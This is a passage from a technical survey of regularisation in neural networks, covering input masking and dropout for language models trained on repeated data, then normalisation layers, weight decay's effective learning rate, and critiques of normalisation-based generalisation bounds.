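Text has no obvious equivalent of flipping an image, because changing a word often changes the meaning. Hiding words is safer. An autoregressive model that normally predicts D from "A B C" can learn to predict it from "A _ C", with different words hidden each time it trains on the text.

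Masking the input appears to be the main reason diffusion language models tolerate repeated training data so well. A diffusion model differs from an autoregressive one in two ways. Its input is masked, and it is trained to restore tokens anywhere in the passage. To separate these effects, Gao and colleagues trained a third model with masked input and the ordinary next-token task. Its loss and test scores followed those of the full diffusion model almost exactly, while the plain autoregressive model overfitted.

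| Model | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive with masked input | 48.0% |
| Full diffusion model | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Ordinary dropout did better than masking, so diffusion is not the only way to make repeated text useful. The benefit depended on placement and strength, since dropout on the attention weights stopped the loss from rising but barely improved the scores, and 50% dropout in the feed-forward layers was too much. The dropout result seems to conflict with Ni and colleagues' finding that masked autoregressive models remained well behind diffusion models. But their models had between one and eight parameters per unique token, compared with 0.2 here, so they were much more prone to memorising.

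Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* against treating all tokens alike, as random masking does. They continued training a pretrained model on a small set of mathematical text for up to 180 epochs. Its accuracy on mathematical problems rose until about epoch 50 and then fell sharply. They divided the validation tokens by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the original model was about each one. The loss on the most predictable half dropped to nearly zero and stayed there. The loss on the least predictable quarter fell and then rose again, so overfitting worsened predictions of the tokens that carry the most information.

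Wang and colleagues' method masks only tokens from the predictable half of the input, which the model can mostly infer from the rest. The masking rate starts low and rises around the time the unmasked model would begin to overfit. For a model with 600 million parameters, average accuracy on five sets of mathematical problems was 44.5% without masking, 44.8% with random masking, 45.0% with ordinary dropout and 45.5% with the new method. Every method was scored at its best point in training, so the 44.5% already includes the benefit of early stopping. The new method's gain was modest, about one point, and was similar for models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary dropout improved the small model's accuracy in mathematics but lowered its score for following instructions from 44.3% to 35.5%.

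Masking delayed overfitting without ending it. The next table shows how the results changed with the highest masking rate.

| Highest masking rate | Epoch with the lowest validation loss | Lowest validation loss | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.704 | 44.3% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.689 | 44.9% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.680 | 43.8% |
| 0.4 | after 125 | 0.670 | 42.7% |

Validation loss improved with every increase in masking, but accuracy peaked at a rate of 0.1. Choosing the rate by validation loss would have selected the least accurate model in the table.

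## Normalisation layers and what they control

Most of the image classifiers and language models in the preceding sections contain normalisation layers, which shift and rescale activations to a standard mean and variance. Engineers add them mainly to make deep networks train faster, but networks that have them often do better on new data too. Researchers have proposed three reasons for this: the layers make optimisation easier, add useful noise, and limit capacity.

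### Five ways to normalise

The first widely used version came from Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*. Training processes examples in small groups called batches. For a unit with activation h, measured before the ReLU, batch normalisation takes the mean μ and variance σ² of that unit's activations over the current batch and computes

γ (h − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

The constant ε, often 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the unit's output can still have whatever scale and mean suits the next layer.

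Other methods use different statistics. Suppose one image gives the four units of a layer the activations 1, 3, 5 and 7. The fourth unit's activation is 3 on each of the other three images in the batch. Its activation of 7 is the weighted sum of two inputs equal to 1, with weights 3 and 4. The table shows the value each method produces from the 7, with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε too small to matter.

| Method | Formula | Numbers used | Result |
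|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | (h − μ)/√(σ² + ε) | this unit on all images in the batch: 7, 3, 3, 3 | 1.73 |
| Layer | (h − μ)/√(σ² + ε) | all units on this image: 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1.34 |
| Group | (h − μ)/√(σ² + ε) | some of the units on this image: 5, 7 | 1.00 |
| RMS | h/√(average of h² + ε) | all units on this image: 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1.53 |
| Weight | w·x/‖w‖ | the unit's weights: 3, 4 | 1.40 |

At test time, batch normalisation uses fixed averages of μ and σ² from training, so a prediction does not depend on the other images in the batch. Large language models mostly use layer or RMS normalisation, both of which work the same way in training and testing.

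### Easier optimisation

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that normalisation steadies the distribution of each layer's inputs, which otherwise shifts whenever the earlier layers change. Their Inception network needed 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Batch normalisation reduced this to 13.3 million, and adding a higher learning rate and several other changes reduced it to 2.1 million.

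In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps mainly by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They added random noise after each normalisation layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The activations became less stable than in a network without normalisation, yet training went almost as well as with ordinary batch normalisation, so steady inputs cannot be the main benefit.

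*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* attributes the benefit of batch normalisation to a smoother loss rather than to reduced internal covariate shift. On a smoother loss, gradients change more gradually as the weights move, so larger steps are safe. The paper proves that when batch normalisation is inserted after a layer, the squared norm of the gradient with respect to that layer's outputs is at most γ²/σ² times its original value, less two terms that are never negative. Here σ is the standard deviation of the layer's outputs over the batch and γ is the learned scale. With σ = 4 and γ = 1, the factor is 1/16.

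The smoother loss that batch normalisation produces explains faster training better than it explains lower test error. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 83% with batch normalisation and 80% without it. With data augmentation, the accuracies were 92% and 88%. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that a smoother loss may lead training to flatter solutions, but they did not test this.

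### Noise from the batch

If the other three images in the example had given the fourth unit activations of 7, 3 and 3, the result for the same image would have been 1.00 instead of 1.73. Each image is batched with different images in every epoch, so its activations vary at random, much as they do under dropout. Ioffe and Szegedy were able to remove dropout from their network and cut its L2 penalty to a fifth. Shuffling the data more thoroughly, so that the same images did not keep appearing in a batch together, raised validation accuracy by about one percentage point.

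Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018) worked out the size of this effect in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*. The mean of a batch of M examples differs from the true mean by about σ/√M, which is 9% of σ for a batch of 128 and 3% for a batch of 1,024. For a single layer, they showed that averaging over this noise is roughly the same as normalising with the true mean and variance and adding a penalty of ζγ² to the loss, where ζ is proportional to 1/M.

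For a linear unit, the penalty strength ζ is 1/(2M), where M is the batch size. Luo and colleagues checked this on a regression problem with 4,096 inputs and noisy targets. Across a range of sample sizes, batch normalisation with M = 32 had nearly the same error on new data as an explicit penalty of 1/64. Both greatly reduced the peak in error at the interpolation threshold. The best penalty for that problem was 0.25, 16 times stronger than the one batch noise provided.

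They also trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 increased the validation loss and lowered accuracy, and 10% dropout recovered much of the difference. Larger batches also make the gradients less noisy, and although they raised the learning rate in proportion to compensate, this comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation. In another test, they fixed a trained network's normalisation statistics and continued training. The training loss fell and the validation loss rose, as one would expect if noise in the statistics had been limiting overfitting. This test isolates normalisation better, but fixing the statistics also turns each normalised layer into an ordinary one, which changes how its weights train.

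Only batch normalisation adds this noise, since the other methods compute their statistics from a single example or from the weights. A ResNet18 with weight normalisation reached about 90% accuracy, and adding dropout raised this to 93%, close to the result with batch normalisation.

### Why weight decay works differently here

Doubling the weights 3 and 4 in the example turns the activation of 7 into 14. It also doubles the unit's activations on every other image, and therefore their mean and standard deviation, so the normalised result stays at 1.73. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) points out that weight decay cannot make a normalised layer's function simpler, because shrinking the weights leaves the function unchanged. With layer normalisation, this holds only if all the weights in the layer shrink by the same factor.

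The length of the weight vector does affect training. If the vector is twice as long, its gradient is half as large, and a step of a given size turns the vector through only half the angle. The learning rate η therefore acts like an effective learning rate of

η/‖w‖²

Changing the weight vector's length does not change the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the vector and each step makes the vector slightly longer. A perpendicular step of 0.5 lengthens a vector of length 5 to about 5.025. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling.

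With decay of strength a, the weights settle where growth and shrinkage balance. If g is the typical size the gradient would have at length 1, a step adds η²g²/‖w‖² to the squared length and decay removes about 2ηa‖w‖². Setting these equal gives an effective learning rate of √(2ηa)/g. Quadrupling the decay thus doubles the effective learning rate, as does quadrupling η. (Van Laarhoven's paper prints the result as proportional to √(η/a), but its own formulas give √(ηa).)

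Experiments support this account. Van Laarhoven trained a small batch-normalised network on CIFAR-10 and reset the weight vectors to length 1 after every step. The strength of weight decay then had almost no effect on test error, except at very high values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without decay the effective learning rate fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs. The schedule of effective learning rates explained nearly all of decay's improvement on new data. Decay therefore still helps, but by changing how the optimiser behaves. It keeps the effective learning rate higher, which makes the updates noisier and tends to reduce overfitting.

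Weight decay still has its ordinary effect on some parameters, including the weights of the final layer, which usually has no normalisation after it. It mostly does not have this effect on the scale γ, because a ReLU passes a change of scale on to the next normalisation layer, which cancels it. *Guidelines for the Regularization of Gammas in Batch Normalization* (2022) concludes that decay on such scales also acts through the effective learning rate. In a ResNet, however, a block's output can reach the end of the network through skip connections that bypass later normalisation layers. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) finds that decay on γ and β can reduce overfitting in ResNets, but only on tasks where the network overfits without it.

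Most current language models normalise the input to each block, not the output of each weight matrix, so shrinking one matrix reduces what its block adds to the skip connection and changes the function the network computes. The strong weight decay that helped Kim and colleagues on scarce text may therefore have worked both by restricting that function, as weight decay ordinarily does, and by changing the effective learning rate.

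### The claim of exponential capacity control

*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) argues that normalisation improves generalisation by lowering the network's Lipschitz constant. Than proves that, without normalisation, some ReLU networks reach the usual upper bound on this constant, which is the product of the layers' spectral norms. This happens, for example, when every weight matrix only multiplies its input by a fixed factor. Ten layers that each multiply by 3 give a Lipschitz constant of 59,049.

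For a network with normalisation, Than multiplies the bound by the Lipschitz constant of each normalisation layer. For batch normalisation this constant is 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's input activations. If σ is 3 in all ten layers, the bound falls from 59,049 to 1, but if σ is 0.5, it rises by a factor of 1,024, to about 60 million. The argument therefore works only if the activations have a variance above 1. In a ResNet18 and a ten-layer ReLU network, Than found that the variances were small at the start of training but soon rose well above 1 in several layers.

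For a ResNet18 with 20 batch-normalisation layers, trained on CIFAR-10, Than estimates that the product of weight norms could reach about 10⁵⁰ and that normalisation reduces the bound by a factor of about 10²⁵. The remaining bound, about 10²⁵, is still far too large to guarantee anything.

The reduction also does not measure how much simpler normalisation made the network. Multiplying one normalised layer's weights by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, so the weight product and the reduction both grow tenfold while the function stays the same. Only their ratio is informative about the trained network. The figure of 10⁵⁰ comes from weights trained with normalisation, and a network trained without it would have ended up with different weights.

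Even the ratio is uncertain, because Than's estimate uses a single standard deviation for each layer, whereas the Lipschitz constant of a batch-normalisation layer depends on the unit with the smallest one. If 511 units have a standard deviation of 18 and one has 0.1, the layer can stretch distances by a factor of 10. But Than's formula overestimates the constant, because it uses the Euclidean norm of the vector of 1/σ values instead of the largest value. For 512 units with σ = 2, the formula gives 11.3, but the true constant is 0.5. The analysis also leaves out skip connections and, as Than acknowledges, the learned scales γ.

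A more basic problem is that batch normalisation does not shrink the hypothesis class. At test time μ and σ are fixed, so normalisation only rescales and shifts each activation. Dividing a unit's weights by σ, multiplying them by γ and adjusting the bias gives an ordinary layer that computes the same function. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) also notes that batch normalisation does not reduce what an architecture can express. Batch normalisation therefore doesn't lower the VC dimension or pseudo-dimension. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained to memorise random labels also used it.

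Limits on the norms can affect the function only if they apply to γ, since the length of w has no effect on it. But γ sets only how widely a unit's output varies over the data, not how steep the function is in every direction. If a unit's weights point in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 0.01, normalisation multiplies the slope by 100. It can therefore amplify small accidental differences between training images.

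Layer normalisation does change the hypothesis class, because it divides by a different σ for each input. But σ can be close to zero, so the worst-case Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε, or 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. With two units, for example, the activations (5.001, 5) become (0.156, −0.156), and (5, 5.001) becomes (−0.156, 0.156). The outputs are 312 times as far apart as the inputs. Twenty such layers would multiply the bound by 10⁵⁰. Ordinary inputs may never come near this worst case, so a useful bound has to depend on the slope near real data.

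### Than's bound from local slopes

Than provides a bound of this kind. Before seeing the data, one divides the input space into K regions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + Σ (n_i/n) d_i S_i + C ( 2.41 √(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n )

Here n_i is the number of training examples in region i, d_i is the average distance between a training example and a new example in that region, and S_i is the Lipschitz constant of the loss within the region. T is the number of regions that contain training examples, and C is the largest possible loss. The middle term is there because the loss on a new example can differ from the loss on a training example in the same region by at most the distance between them times S_i. The last term accounts for the chance that the training set has too many examples in some regions and too few in others.

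The bound applies to the trained network and allows the function to be very steep in regions without data. But its last term grows with the number of regions. With C = 1, δ = 0.05, 50,000 examples and training data in every region, that term is 0.09 for 10 regions, 0.34 for 100 and 1.5 for 1,000. The bound is therefore useful only with a few large regions, but the images in such regions are far apart. If the average distance is 0.5, the slopes must average less than 0.2 to keep the middle term below 0.1.

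Than's corollary for normalised networks again removes the local slopes, replacing each S_i with the bound for the whole network, the product of weight norms divided by the standard deviations. For the ResNet18 this makes the middle term about 10²⁵ instead of 0.1. The corollary also ignores changes in the correct label within a region, so each region would have to contain images of only one class.

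Than's experiments track weight norms, activation variances and training accuracy. They do not measure the local slopes or check whether these slopes predict the generalisation gap, which is needed to test the theory. The slopes might be far smaller than the product of the layers' bounds, as they are in the tent-map network.

### A bound for weight-normalised networks

Weight normalisation is easier to analyse because it uses no activation statistics. Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization*, bound the generalisation gap of a network with L hidden layers by

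( 4(2 + ρ)(1 + ρ)(√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) + 2(1 + (1 + ρ)²)√(2 ln(2/δ)) ) / √n

The last layer's weights, which are not normalised, start at length 1 and may move a distance of at most ρ. The theorem assumes squared loss, inputs of length 1, labels between −1 and 1, and a smooth activation that maps 0 to 0, such as tanh.

With ρ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.63 for 10 hidden layers and 1.03 for 40, at any width. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of at most 1, so the 10-layer bound is informative if the training loss is low. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + ρ at any depth.

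These results depend on how the model scales each layer. Every unit's weight vector has length 1, and each layer divides its activations by the square root of its width, so every hidden layer has an effective Frobenius norm of 1. The product of the norms is therefore also 1, and the peeling argument of Golowich and colleagues leaves only a factor of √L.

Layers with norms this small can preserve a signal through a deep network only if they are close to rank one. If the units' weight vectors point in random directions, a layer of width 1,000 shrinks its signal by a factor of about 32, and ten such layers shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

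In practice, weight normalisation gives each unit a learned scale, which can offset the shrinkage. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues keep these scales fixed. If the scales were learned, the layers' norms could grow again, and the product of norms would reappear in the bound. Their experiments measure only how fast networks with two hidden layers train, so they do not test the bound.
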